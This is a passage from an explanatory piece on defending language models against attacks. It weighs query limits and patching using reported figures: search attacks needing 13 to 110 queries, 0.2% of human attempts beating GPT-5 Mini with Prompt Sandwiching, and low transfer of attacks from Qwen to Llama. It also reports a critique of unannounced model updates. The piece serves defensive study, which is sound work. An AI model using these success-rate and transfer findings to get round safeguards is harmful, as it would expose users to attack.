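Query limits could also help, but they would have to be strict. When the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. The human attackers as a group used queries more efficiently than the search attack, but some targets still took them many attempts. In one contest task, only 0.2% of their submissions beat GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. If every attempt were that likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 350 attempts for a 50% chance of success. The attacker could practice on another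 model, but only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues tried them once on Llama with the same defense.

Patching protects users from known attacks, but a patch that blocks only those attacks is like changing the toy cipher's shift from 13 to 14. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defenses and secrecy have protected users, but they object that developers often update these systems without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell which version they tested or check whether a later one is safer.
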